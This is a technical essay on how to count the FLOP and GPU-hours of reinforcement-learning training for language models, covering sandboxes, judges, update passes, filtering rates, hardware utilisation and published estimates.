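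The number of cores a sandbox requests is also a poor measure of how many it uses, because it spends most of its time waiting for the policy to write the next command. In two groups of Amazon's runs, this waiting took up 74–91% of a sandbox's lifetime. Huang and colleagues found that about 90% of sandboxes used at most 5% of the CPU capacity they had requested. If the running example were a coding task with all 8,192 rollouts of a step active at once, their sandboxes would request about 16,400 virtual CPUs and 64 TiB of memory. One of Amazon's node types has room for 21 of these sandboxes, so the step would need about 390 nodes. DeepSeek has run 3,200 containers on a single node by letting them share capacity that most of them don't use. At that density, the step would need only three nodes.

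FLOP counts leave all of this out, which I think is right for almost every purpose.

A server core can perform very roughly 10¹¹ floating-point operations per second at best, so all 30,000 cores in DeepSeek's unit could perform about 3 × 10¹⁵, which three Nvidia H100 accelerators can match at peak speed. Compiling code and running tests also consist largely of operations on integers and text, which aren't FLOP.

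The case for counting CPUs is stronger in a budget. Yan and colleagues put the cost of sandboxes at 1.7–4.0% of the cost of the GPUs, depending on whether they divide up shared machines by CPU or by memory. The share could be much larger for an agent that runs long simulations. The most useful record is probably a separate line in core-hours or dollars. It should leave out CPUs that the price of a GPU-hour already includes, as in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), where the sandboxes run on CPUs alongside the accelerators. Patel and AJ found in 2025 that most environments ran on separate CPU-only servers.

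Some environments use accelerators. DeepSeek's system, for instance, can reserve a GPU for a sandbox that tests GPU code. If an environment calls a language model, perhaps to play a customer, that model's compute is counted the same way as a judge's.

Developers can also rent sandboxes. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) names Modal, E2B and Volcano veFaaS as services that RL software uses, and warns that they can be expensive at the scale of RL. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, hit their account's limits at 960 simultaneous rollouts, and some sandboxes failed to start while others took an hour. Sandbox failures can also waste model compute, since a rollout that breaks off halfway has already used FLOP. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* attributes 36% of its RL software failures to sandboxes and tool calls.

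### Judges that belong to another company

When a developer scores rollouts with another company's model through an API, the computation runs on hardware the developer neither owns nor rents by the hour, and it is easily left out of the reported compute. For example, *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests models that judge video and does not train a policy, lists tokens and dollars for hosted judges but GPU-hours and dollars for self-hosted ones. *RubricEM* reports 10,368 GPU-hours for its main run and estimates API costs separately. The API also limited the run's speed, so the developers halved the number of GPUs after a week because the extra ones would have sat idle.

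The main argument for including an outside judge is that the policy gets the same training signal wherever the judge runs. If outside judges were excluded, moving the judge in the running example to another company would reduce the count for writing and scoring from 1.1 × 10²² to 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP without changing the resulting model. A regulatory threshold that excluded outside judges would therefore give developers an incentive to outsource judging.

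The practical argument against counting a proprietary judge's compute is that the seller rarely discloses how many active parameters the model has, so the developer knows the tokens from its bill but not the FLOP. If the parameter count, N_J, could be anywhere from 10 to 100 billion, the estimate spans a factor of ten. That uncertainty is a reason to report the estimate separately with its range, or to report only the tokens, rather than to enter zero. The problem may be smaller in very large runs, since *R-Align* (2026) calls a proprietary judge prohibitively expensive for the frequent queries that RL requires.

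Judges on the developer's own hardware don't have this problem, and their compute belongs in the total. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the judges run on the same cluster as the policy's training and generation, so GPU-hours for the whole cluster would already include them.

### Training the reward model

Training the reward model or judge also takes compute. *Nemotron 3 Nano* does this training with RL, using a 235-billion-parameter model (22 billion active) and eight attempts at each of 128 prompts per step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, finds reported compute ranging from a few GPU-hours to several thousand.

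Training the judge may take little compute compared with using it in a long run. *REAL* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge in 500 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. These chips have a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the training took at most 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a tenth of the compute used for judging in the running example. In a short run with few rollouts, training the judge could easily take more compute than using it.

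The compute used to train a judge can be included because the policy's training depends on it. Zhao and colleagues also point out that judges are typically specific to one RL job, so there may be no other run to attribute this compute to. However, some judges serve several runs, and counting their training in full each time would inflate the total. It is also unclear where to stop counting. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a judge on data from a 397-billion-parameter model, then scores that judge during RL with a second, 35-billion-parameter judge, which also had to be trained.

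A workable rule is to count the compute the developer used to train reward models for the run, report it on a separate line, and divide it among runs that share a model. That line includes the generation and scoring used in the training, but not the pretraining of the models involved. The European Commission's exemption for reward-model training makes reporting easier, but it treats two developers differently if one trains a judge and the other uses the same compute for more rollouts.

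### A policy that scores its own answers

There is a straightforward case for including the compute a policy uses to judge its own answers. Judging an answer takes extra passes through the policy's parameters, and the formula counts those operations even when no second model is involved. The developer runs the model on its own hardware and knows both N and the number of tokens.

Counting these assessments exactly once is harder. If the policy assesses a rollout immediately after writing it, it may be able to reuse the key-value cache and process only the instructions and its assessment. In the running example, writing 1,000 tokens per assessment would then take about 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Starting from an empty cache would bring the total back to 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The developer's logs may also include the assessments among the policy's generated tokens, in which case a separate scoring term would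 count them twice.

A method labeled "self-judging" may still use a separate model as the judge. *Each Prompt Matters* uses the label for a method in which a frozen model with 8 billion parameters, not the policy itself, does the scoring, so N for scoring should be the judge's parameter count.

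## Counting the update step and adding up the total

The training software uses the scored rollouts to update the policy. As in pretraining, one pass over D tokens takes 6 × N × D FLOP. The running example trains once on each of its 8.2 × 10¹⁰ tokens, which takes 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, three times as much as generating them. The pretraining formula covers only this update and leaves out the compute used to generate the rollouts.

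The update also processes tokens that the policy read but didn't write. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) therefore counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each token of the answer during generation, and 6 for each token of the prompt and answer during the update. The prompts in its GRPO run are short and make up only about 2% of the tokens in the update. The difference is much larger for agents. The agent in the earlier example wrote 10,000 tokens but ended with a history of 51,200, and the update processes the whole history. The software doesn't train the policy to predict the tool outputs, but the tokens written later depend on them, so the backward pass has to run through them.

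### Why the trainer repeats the forward pass

Of the 6N FLOP in the update, 2N go to a forward pass over text that the policy already processed while generating it. The trainer normally can't reuse that earlier pass because it needs the activations, the inputs to each layer for every token, to compute the gradients. An inference engine discards these and keeps only the key-value cache. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) points out that storing activations for long rollouts often makes memory the bottleneck of the backward pass.

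Keeping the activations would take a lot of memory. If the running example's policy has 64 layers and a width of 5,120, saving one list of 16-bit numbers per layer would take about 0.66 MB per token, or 54 TB for the 8,192 rollouts of a single step. The backward pass needs several such lists per layer. Many recipes also split a batch of rollouts into several updates, and the first update changes the parameters, so the saved activations would then be out of date.

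Some published counts omit the second forward pass. Epoch AI's formula for R1-Zero uses 8 FLOP per active parameter per token for the first gradient step on a batch, with 4 for generation, including attention, and 4 for the backward pass. Adding the trainer's own forward pass would bring the total to about 10. *Neural Thickets* (2026) also counts one forward pass through the policy, where most software makes two.

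Pretraining on text that another model wrote would require the full 6N, and there seems to be no good reason to treat text that the policy wrote differently. The usual convention excludes recomputation in pretraining, which could be used to defend omitting the update's forward pass. But recomputation repeats work within one training step to save memory, whereas in RL the earlier pass generates the data and the later one is part of training on them.

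### Recomputed token probabilities

Many trainers make another forward pass before the update begins. PPO and GRPO cap each update based on the probability the policy gave each token when it generated it. The inference engine can record this probability, but the trainer may not be able to rely on it. Gholipour and colleagues explain that two engines with identical parameters can assign different probabilities to the same token because they differ in numerical precision and low-level arithmetic code.

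In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) show how much such small differences can matter. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using some GPUs to generate rollouts and others to update the model. When both sets of GPUs computed the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, the fitted curve levelled off at a pass rate of 0.61 instead of 0.52.

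A common remedy is to run the finished rollouts through the trainer's copy of the policy before updating it, which adds 2N FLOPs per token. This extra pass isn't needed if the software makes only one update per batch, because the policy hasn't changed yet and the update's own forward pass supplies the old probabilities. Other recipes use the generator's probabilities. The method of Khatri and colleagues compares the trainer's current probabilities directly with the generator's old ones, and *Allspark* (2026) saves the probability of each token as the policy samples it. An outsider who doesn't know the software is therefore unsure whether to count the extra 2N per token.

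### Reference model and critic

A reference model is as large as the policy, so running the rollouts through it takes another 2N FLOPs per token. DeepSeek replaced its reference model with the latest policy from time to time, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, but this doesn't change the count.

Many newer recipes have no reference model. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty because a policy that learns to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. Khatri and colleagues also leave it out and cite other large training runs that do the same.

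PPO adds a critic, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token to make predictions and another 6 to train on the same rollouts. A critic as large as the policy therefore adds 8N FLOP per token, as much as the least compute-intensive version of GRPO uses in total.

The table below adds up the terms per written token, assuming that all models are the same size, prompts are short, and the software trains once on every rollout. The last column applies each total to the running example, without its judge.

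| Method | Terms | FLOP per written token | Running example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leanest GRPO | writing 2N, update 6N | 8N | 2.1 × 10²² |
| GRPO with recomputed probabilities | the above + 2N | 10N | 2.6 × 10²² |
| GRPO that also has a reference model | the above + 2N | 12N | 3.1 × 10²² |
| PPO with a reward model and critic | the above + reward model 2N, critic 2N + 6N | 22N | 5.8 × 10²² |

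Published totals can agree without counting the same work. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) gets 10N by adding up writing, recomputing probabilities and the update. *sGPO* (2026) also lists 10N, but it counts a reference model instead of the recomputed probabilities. Its formula for the total then uses 12N, which it gives as the compute for *DAPO*, although DAPO has no reference model. A recipe that both recomputes probabilities and runs a reference model does use 12N. *Neural Thickets* puts GRPO at 8N and PPO at 14N. Its 8N includes a reference model, so it matches the first row of the table only by coincidence.

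### Updates and passes

The 6N applies to each pass over a rollout, and the number of passes is easy to confuse with the number of updates. Like the running example, *DAPO* generates 16 answers to each of 512 prompts. It makes 16 updates per batch, but each update uses a different 512 of the 8,192 rollouts, so the policy trains on each rollout only once.

Epoch AI's formula adds 6 FLOP per parameter per token for every additional gradient step on a batch, which is correct only if each step processes the whole batch again. For *DAPO*, which takes 16 steps per batch, the formula would give 98 FLOP per parameter per token, when the correct figure is 8 or 10. This error doesn't affect Epoch AI's own estimate, which assumes one step per batch.

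Some recipes train on the same rollouts repeatedly. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) describes a method that keeps old rollouts and mixes them into later updates. The policy then generates fewer new tokens for the same amount of update compute.

### The fraction of tokens that reach the update

More often, developers train on less text than the policy writes. Let f be the trained fraction, meaning the number of written tokens that go through the update divided by the number the policy wrote. For the leanest GRPO, the total per written token becomes

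2N + 6fN.

*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also separates sampling from the update, counting 2N FLOPs for each sampled token and 6N for each token in the update. If f is 1, the total is 8N per sampled token, and sampling accounts for 25% of it. If f is 0.25, the total falls to 3.5N and sampling's share rises to 57%.

Developers discard rollouts for several reasons, the most common probably being that all answers in a group got the same score. Another is excessive length. *DAPO* tested a filter that ignores answers cut off at the length limit, because punishing sound reasoning for its length adds noise. When generation and training run at the same time, some rollouts become stale before the trainer uses them. *Allspark* discards groups that are more than two updates old. It also has the policy generate eight rollouts to decide whether a prompt is worth using, and never trains on them.

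Rollouts lower f only if the software removes them from the update. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that the backward pass still computes the gradients of a rollout with zero advantage before multiplying them by zero. A paper that says it "masks" some rollouts may therefore have used the full 6N on them.

The total depends as much on what the software does after discarding a group as on how many groups it discards. Khatri and colleagues distinguish two approaches. With zero-variance filtering, the software trains on the smaller batch that remains, so a lower f reduces the total. With dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* uses, the software keeps generating until the batch is full again. The update stays the same size but the policy generates more, so a lower f raises the total.

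Dynamic sampling also changes the meaning of a training step. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that papers using it report learning steps, and that the number of sampling steps is usually a multiple of that, for instance five times as many. *DAPO* reports that it beat DeepSeek's RL result on a 32-billion-parameter model with half the training steps, but this doesn't imply half the compute. If half of the groups were unusable, half as many steps would require just as many rollouts, assuming equal batches. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling needn't slow training, because the longest answers determine how long generation takes. That may well be true, but generating the extra tokens still uses additional FLOP.

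### Published filtering rates

How often a group turns out useless depends on how difficult the problems are for the policy. If it solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With 16 answers, this is 81% at p = 0.9 but only 15% at p = 0.99. A larger group helps, and at p = 0.99 a group of 64 would be usable 47% of the time. (*Single-stream Policy Optimization* gives a different formula, 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, for the expected number of answers. It applies to software that keeps sampling the same prompt until it has one success and one failure, whereas *DAPO* discards the group and moves on to other prompts.)

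The trained fraction therefore tends to fall as the policy learns to solve its training problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) tracked this for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 mathematics problems. Late in training, the model solved about 75% of the problems on every attempt and failed about 5% on every attempt, which left roughly 20% to learn from. Developers can slow the decline by removing easy problems. Khatri and colleagues permanently remove any problem that the policy has solved at least 90% of the time.

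Early in training, the opposite problem is common, and many prompts get no correct answers. In *TinyV* (2025), a rule-based verifier found no correct answer for 50% of the prompts. When a language model checked the same answers, that share fell to 35%, because the rules had rejected correct answers in unexpected formats. An unreliable verifier can therefore waste the compute used to generate rollouts that would have been useful.

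*Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a 14-billion-parameter model for school mathematics, reports that dynamic sampling generated up to 3 to 9 times as many samples as a batch needed. Some of the surplus was usable and was discarded only because the batch was already full. The developers began saving these rollouts for the next batch, which reduced the data the run consumed and improved the results.

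The table converts these rates into compute for the leanest version of GRPO. The trained-tokens column matters if you start from the published batch size and number of steps.

| f | FLOP per written token | Share of writing | FLOP per trained token | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8N | 25% | 8N | no filtering |
| 0.5 | 5N | 40% | 10N | *TinyV*, early in training |
| 0.33 | 4N | 50% | 12N | *Confucius3-Math*, lower figure |
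| 0.2 | 3.2N | 63% | 16N | *Composition-RL*, late in training |
| 0.11 | 2.7N | 75% | 24N | *Confucius3-Math*, higher figure |

These conversions are rough because most of the rates count prompts or samples, while f counts tokens, and models tend to write longer answers to harder problems. The true f is probably somewhat higher than the share of usable prompts if the discarded groups are mostly problems the policy always solves, and lower if they are mostly problems it never solves. The rates also describe particular phases of training, so a run that ends at 0.2 may have averaged 0.5.

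GPU time is a poor substitute for f because it depends on how fast the hardware performs each task as well as on the number of tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models, reports about five times as much GPU use for inference as for training in its 32-billion-parameter reasoning run. The software kept generating new answers to replace discarded ones, but the trainer also spent 75% of the time waiting for data.

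### The complete formula

With all the terms in place, the compute of an RL stage is

C ≈ 2 × N × D_gen + 2 × N × (a + b) × D_fwd + 6 × N × E × D_upd + N_c × (2 × D_fwd + 6 × E × D_upd) + S,

where

- C is the total in FLOP, without attention;
- N is the number of active parameters of the policy;
- D_gen is the number of tokens that the policy writes and reads during generation, including prompts, tool outputs and anything it has to read again;
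- D_fwd is the number of tokens in finished rollouts that go through the extra forward passes;
- a is 1 if the trainer recomputes token probabilities, and 0 if not;
- b is 1 if there is a reference model, and 0 if not;
- D_upd is the number of tokens in the rollouts that reach the update, including their prompts and tool outputs;
- E is the number of passes the update makes over them;
- N_c is the number of active parameters of the critic, or 0 if there is none;
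- S is the compute of all reward models and judges.

When prompts are short, D_upd is about f × D_gen. D_fwd depends on when the software filters rollouts. It equals D_upd if filtering happens as soon as the scores arrive, and covers every rollout if filtering happens just before the update. S covers every scored rollout, because the scores determine which groups the software discards. The formula assumes that the critic trains on the same tokens as the policy, for the same number of passes.

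### The running example

The running example is GRPO with recomputed probabilities, a reference model and a 32-billion-parameter judge. It trains once on every rollout.

| Term | FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| Writing the rollouts | 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| Recomputing token probabilities | 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| Reference model | 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| Update | 1.6 × 10²² |
| Judge | 5.8 × 10²¹ |
| Total | 3.7 × 10²² |

The pretraining formula gives 1.6 × 10²², which is too low by a factor of 2.4. Counting attention would raise the total to about 4.1 × 10²², but it would raise the update in nearly the same proportion, so the factor would hardly change.

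The example fixes several choices that an outsider usually has to guess, and the next table changes them one at a time. In the two filtering rows, the software filters before the extra forward passes.

| Change | Total FLOP | Relative to 3.7 × 10²² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f = 0.25, same number of written tokens | 1.8 × 10²² | 0.5 |
| f = 0.25, same number of trained tokens | 7.0 × 10²² | 1.9 |
| Two passes over each rollout | 5.3 × 10²² | 1.4 |
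| Four passes over each rollout | 8.4 × 10²² | 2.3 |
| No judge | 3.1 × 10²² | 0.8 |
| Four assessments per rollout, each reading it again | 5.5 × 10²² | 1.5 |
| No recomputed probabilities or reference model | 2.7 × 10²² | 0.7 |

The trained fraction, f, affects the total most. The same value of f can halve the total or nearly double it, depending on whether the known token count covers the tokens the policy generated or only those it trained on. A paper that gives only its batch size and number of steps may not make clear which count applies, and the two readings differ by a factor of four. At the higher figure from *Confucius3-Math*, with the number of trained tokens fixed, the total would reach 1.3 × 10²³, eight times what the pretraining formula gives. Much of the increase comes from the judge, which also has to score the discarded rollouts.

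Four passes would change the total even more than f = 0.25 does, but the number of passes is easier to find out. Developers choose it in advance, and papers that describe their training settings often include it. The trained fraction, however, depends on the run and drifts as the policy improves. Developers would therefore help most by reporting the total number of tokens the policy generated, counted before any filtering.

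## From operations to GPU-hours: why RL uses hardware less fully than pretraining

The running example takes 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. To find out how much hardware time that requires, divide it by the speed the hardware actually sustains:

GPU-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600).

An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives the following times.

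| Utilisation | H100-hours for the running example |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 26,000 |
| 20% | 52,000 |
| 5% | 208,000 |

Utilisation therefore matters as much as any term in the count. Even in pretraining, it can be well below 40%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives 21% for steady pretraining on 6,144 Nvidia GB300s, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Only 77% of the run's 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model. The rest went to failures, repeated work and other uses of the cluster, so utilisation over all the reserved hours was closer to 14%.

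RL usually gets even less out of the hardware, mostly because of the way models write text.

### Fetching the parameters for every token

To generate one token, a chip has to fetch every active parameter from memory, but it performs only 2 FLOP with each. The 32 billion parameters in the running example take up 64 GB at 16 bits each. If the policy generated one rollout at a time, the chip would do 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for every 6.4 × 10¹⁰ bytes it fetched, or 1 FLOP per byte. An H100 fetches about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second and could do 295 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so its utilisation would be about 0.3%.

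Inference engines therefore write many rollouts together, so that each parameter they fetch serves all of them. With 64 rollouts, the chip would do 64 FLOP per byte if it had to fetch only parameters. But each rollout also has its own key-value cache, which the chip fetches again for every new token. If the cache takes 0.26 MB per token, which is typical of open models this size, 64 rollouts of 5,000 tokens each add 84 GB. The ratio drops to about 28 FLOP per byte, and utilisation can't exceed about 9%. (Spreading the model over several chips doesn't change the ratio.)

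Mixture-of-experts models make this harder because different tokens use different experts. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, chosen at random, a batch of 64 tokens uses about 87% of the experts. The chip then fetches most of the model's parameters but uses only a small fraction of them in the arithmetic for each token.

Prefill and the update largely avoid the problem, since they process thousands of tokens for each fetch.

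Published figures for decoding are similar to this estimate. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) describes a batch of 64 that needs about 11 FLOP per byte on an Nvidia H20, which can do 74 FLOP per byte. At 80% of its memory bandwidth, the chip reaches only 12% of its peak arithmetic speed. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured about 10% of peak on an H100 for two audio-language models and 3.28% for a smaller one with 1.7 billion parameters. These figures don't come from RL, but a policy also generates its rollouts by decoding.

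Monitoring tools can hide underused hardware. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that a GPU can appear busy while it waits for memory, even though its rate of useful arithmetic has dropped.

One remedy is to store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the bytes to fetch. Qiu, Yu and colleagues tested this at Nvidia in *FP8-RL* (2026), on an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote up to 20,000 tokens per answer. Using 8 bits for the main matrix multiplications raised rollout throughput by about 20%, and using them only for the cache raised it by 38%. Using 8 bits for both, and for attention, raised it by 44%. The cache mattered so much because it had been filling the GPUs' memory, which forced the engine to evict unfinished rollouts and later repeat some of their computation. A smaller cache made evictions less frequent.

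Lower precision also has drawbacks. The software has to convert the new parameters to 8 bits after every update, and the 8-bit policy assigns slightly different probabilities to tokens than the trainer's copy does. When Qiu and colleagues didn't correct for this difference, accuracy fell noticeably.

### Waiting for the longest rollout

A batch of 64 rollouts shrinks as the shorter ones finish. By the end, the engine may be generating only one or two, with utilisation close to that of a single rollout.

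Qin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Seer*, measured how much time RL workloads at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, spend waiting for the longest answers. Answers ranged from a few hundred to 96,000 tokens. In a run with a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model, the final period, when only a few very long answers remained, took up nearly half the rollout time.

Giving the idle GPUs some of the remaining work helps little, because each token in a rollout depends on the ones before it and the GPUs would have to communicate constantly. Seer instead tries to avoid leaving long answers until the end. Answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, so it generates one early and uses it to predict the lengths of the others. It then starts the long ones first and splits all of them into chunks that it can move between machines. This raised rollout throughput by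 44–104% over a well-tuned synchronous system, without changing which version of the policy generated the training data.

Slow tools make the problem worse for agents, since a rollout with few tokens can still finish last if it has to wait for a test suite.

### Waiting between generators and trainers

Many RL systems use some GPUs as generators, which write rollouts, and others as trainers, which update the policy. In synchronous training, the trainers wait until every rollout in the batch has a score, and the generators then wait for the updated policy. In *ThunderSync*, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent on four generator GPUs and four trainer GPUs, and found the trainers idle for 49.5% of each step. They cite earlier work that reports up to 81%.

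Using the same GPUs for both jobs in turn avoids this wait. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which developers also don't have to decide how many GPUs each job needs. But the longest rollouts can still hold up every GPU unless training is allowed to interrupt them.

After the update, the system has to copy the new parameters to the generators, including every expert of a mixture-of-experts model, even though each token uses only some of them. Beam has 501 billion parameters, so a 16-bit copy is about 1 TB. Its generators fetch the parameters directly from the trainers' memory, pass them on to one another, and pause while they check the result. In the workloads that Qin and colleagues measured, updating the weights took only 2–6% of each step, so copying is probably a minor cause of low utilisation in a well-built system.

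### Asynchronous training and stale rollouts

In asynchronous training, the generators keep producing responses while the trainers update the policy, so neither waits for the other to finish a whole batch. DeepSeek now uses this method for nearly all its RL tasks. Reflection used it to train Beam, with up to 8,576 GPUs generating and 1,920 training, but its report gives no utilisation figure for RL.

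The drawback is staleness, meaning the trainer learns from rollouts written by an older version of the policy. The software can correct for this by weighting each token or rollout by how much more or less likely the current policy is to write it than the older version was. But as *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains, a few of these weights can become very large, and their rollouts then dominate the update and may destabilise training. Qin and colleagues add that short answers finish sooner and so are overrepresented in early batches. They report that many developers still prefer synchronous training for these reasons.

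*ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) argues that a staleness limit of one version is too tight to hide the longest rollouts, while a loose limit harms learning and eventually saves little more time. GPUs in asynchronous systems can still sit idle when trainers run out of finished rollouts or generators get too far ahead. In the paper's tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, idle time reached 60% of a step under some divisions of the GPUs between training and generation. The best division changes during training as answers get longer.

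Staleness can also add FLOP. When Beam's parameters change in the middle of an agent's rollout, the engine finishes the current turn with the old cache and then recomputes the entire context for the next turn. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes a method that discards some finished rollouts when too many are waiting, which wastes the compute used to generate them. The method still matched the performance of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time, so training can take fewer GPU-hours even when it does more arithmetic per useful rollout.

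Kang and colleagues removed much of the waiting without accepting stale rollouts. In GRPO, the advantage is a single number that multiplies a rollout's gradient, so the trainer can compute the gradient before it knows the advantage. Their software starts as soon as a rollout has its score. It keeps one running sum of the gradients and another of the gradients multiplied by their rewards:

G₁ = Σ rᵢHᵢ and G₂ = Σ Hᵢ,

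where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and Hᵢ its gradient. Once the whole group has finished, its mean reward μ and standard deviation σ are known, and (G₁ − μG₂)/σ, divided by the group size, gives the same update as waiting would have done.

A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a given score on a software-engineering benchmark after 121.3 GPU-hours, compared with 233.5 for ordinary synchronous training. After 128 GPU-hours, it also scored 1.27 to 2.47 percentage points higher than an asynchronous version, depending on the benchmark and training method. This is reasonable evidence that staleness hurts training, but the experiments used only eight GPUs, and waiting for a whole batch may be less efficient on thousands. The method probably also saves less compute through filtering, since it starts computing gradients before it is clear whether all rollouts in a group will get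 the same score.

### A share of time is not a share of FLOP

Systems papers often report how much of each training step goes to rollouts. Qiu and colleagues cite a figure of about 80% from *Seer*, whose measurements vary between models:

| Model | Rollouts | Training | Updating weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonlight | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K2 | 87% | 10% | 3% |

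*EfficientRollout* (2026) found that generating rollouts took nearly 70% of the time on average in its own setup. These figures are all shares of time; in the leanest version of GRPO, generation takes only 25% of the FLOP if the trainer uses every rollout once. If the GPUs reach 3% utilisation during generation and 30% during the update, generation takes 77% of the time, close to the figure from *Seer*, and utilisation over the whole step is about 9%.

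Confusing the two shares can cause a large error. If someone knows that the update takes 6N FLOP per token and assumes this is 20% of the total, they would estimate a total of 30N, but the leanest form of GRPO takes 8N.

If rollouts take 80% of a training step and their throughput rises by 44%, the step gets about 24% shorter. The token and FLOP counts stay the same, except for any repeated work the change avoids.

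Utilisation figures from RL software may also cover only part of a step. *Planner-R1* (2025) reports that the figure shown by verl, a widely used framework, covers policy updates but not rollout generation or the reference model. In the example above, verl would show 30%. Applying that figure to the whole run would underestimate the GPU-hours by a factor of more than three.

### Epoch AI's assumptions

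Without measurements for a whole RL run, outsiders have to assume a utilisation rate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026, for Epoch AI) does this to convert published models' training compute into dollars. It assumes 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a range that includes both of Beam's pretraining figures.

Their assumptions for RL are inconsistent. The main text gives a range of 5–20%, but the appendix, which describes the simulation behind the results, gives 1% and 10% as the 10th and 90th percentiles. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is about 10% in the main text and 3.2% in the appendix.

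| | Text, 5–20% | Appendix, 1–10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100-hours for the running example, middle of the range | 104,000 | 329,000 |
| H100-hours, whole range | 52,000–208,000 | 104,000–1,040,000 |

At about $2.10 per GPU-hour, near the middle of the prices that Denain and Wu assume, the run would cost about $220,000 at 10% utilisation and $690,000 at 3.2%. The error goes the other way if the GPU-hours are known and the FLOP are not. A run of 100,000 H100-hours would be 3.6 × 10²² FLOP at 10% utilisation and 1.1 × 10²² at 3.2%.

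The simulation probably used the appendix's range, since the appendix describes the setup in detail. Data from a large academic and industrial study offer a rough check on whether that range is also closer to the truth.

### ScaleRL and compute measured in GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s to test whether they could predict the results of long RL runs from short ones. A standard run of their 8-billion-parameter mathematics model used 48 prompts per step and generated 16 answers to each. It ran on 80 GPUs, with 64 generating rollouts and 16 training the policy.

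They first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to check that each still helped. Finally, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps, with a larger batch.

They measured progress as the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems and fitted a curve that levels off:

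R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the level the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

For the longest run, a curve fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted that the pass rate would level off at A = 0.645, and it did level off near 0.65. A power law, the kind of curve researchers usually fit to pretraining, was fitted to the same data and predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. With the fitted values C_mid ≈ 10,900 and B = 1.70, the first 50,000 GPU-hours produce about 93% of the possible gain and the next 50,000 produce about 5%.

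Three repeated runs suggest an error of about 0.02 in A. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also closely matched the results up to 45,000. This is good evidence that stable recipes are predictable on problems like those used in training, but weaker evidence about other recipes, some of which became unstable well before 16,000 GPU-hours.

GPU-hours suit this purpose because they include time lost to idle trainers, slow decoding, communication between chips and copying weights, which a FLOP count misses. They also reflect differences that a step count would hide. The longest run took about 13.5 GPU-hours per step, compared with about 1.5 in most of the smaller ones.

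Measuring compute in GPU-hours makes it harder to tell why one method is better than another, though. Khatri and colleagues compared two asynchronous methods and preferred PipelineRL, in which the generators switch to new parameters mid-rollout and the trainers can get at most eight steps ahead of them. PipelineRL reached a similar pass rate with considerably less compute. They attribute this partly to less idle time and partly to fresher rollouts. A FLOP count would reflect only the gain from fresher rollouts, while a curve over GPU-hours combines both gains.

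The study doesn't report utilisation for a whole run, but its settings allow a rough upper bound. About 1,000 steps of a standard run took 1,500 GPU-hours. With 768 answers per step and a limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer, the policy generated at most 1.1 × 10¹⁰ tokens. At 8N FLOP per token, that is 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, excluding attention. A GB200 peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per GPU, so utilisation was at most about 5%, and lower if the average answer was well short of the limit. This favours the range in Epoch AI's appendix. But a small model on such a fast chip may have unusually low utilisation, and larger models could do better.

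The fitted GPU-hours don't carry over to other hardware. A chip that did everything twice as fast would halve C_mid and leave A and B unchanged, but real chips don't speed up every part of RL equally. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic and about 20% more memory bandwidth, so it might generate rollouts at least as fast but take more than six times as long for the update. No single conversion factor between H20-hours and H100-hours would work for both a run that discards most of its rollouts and one that trains on each of them several times.

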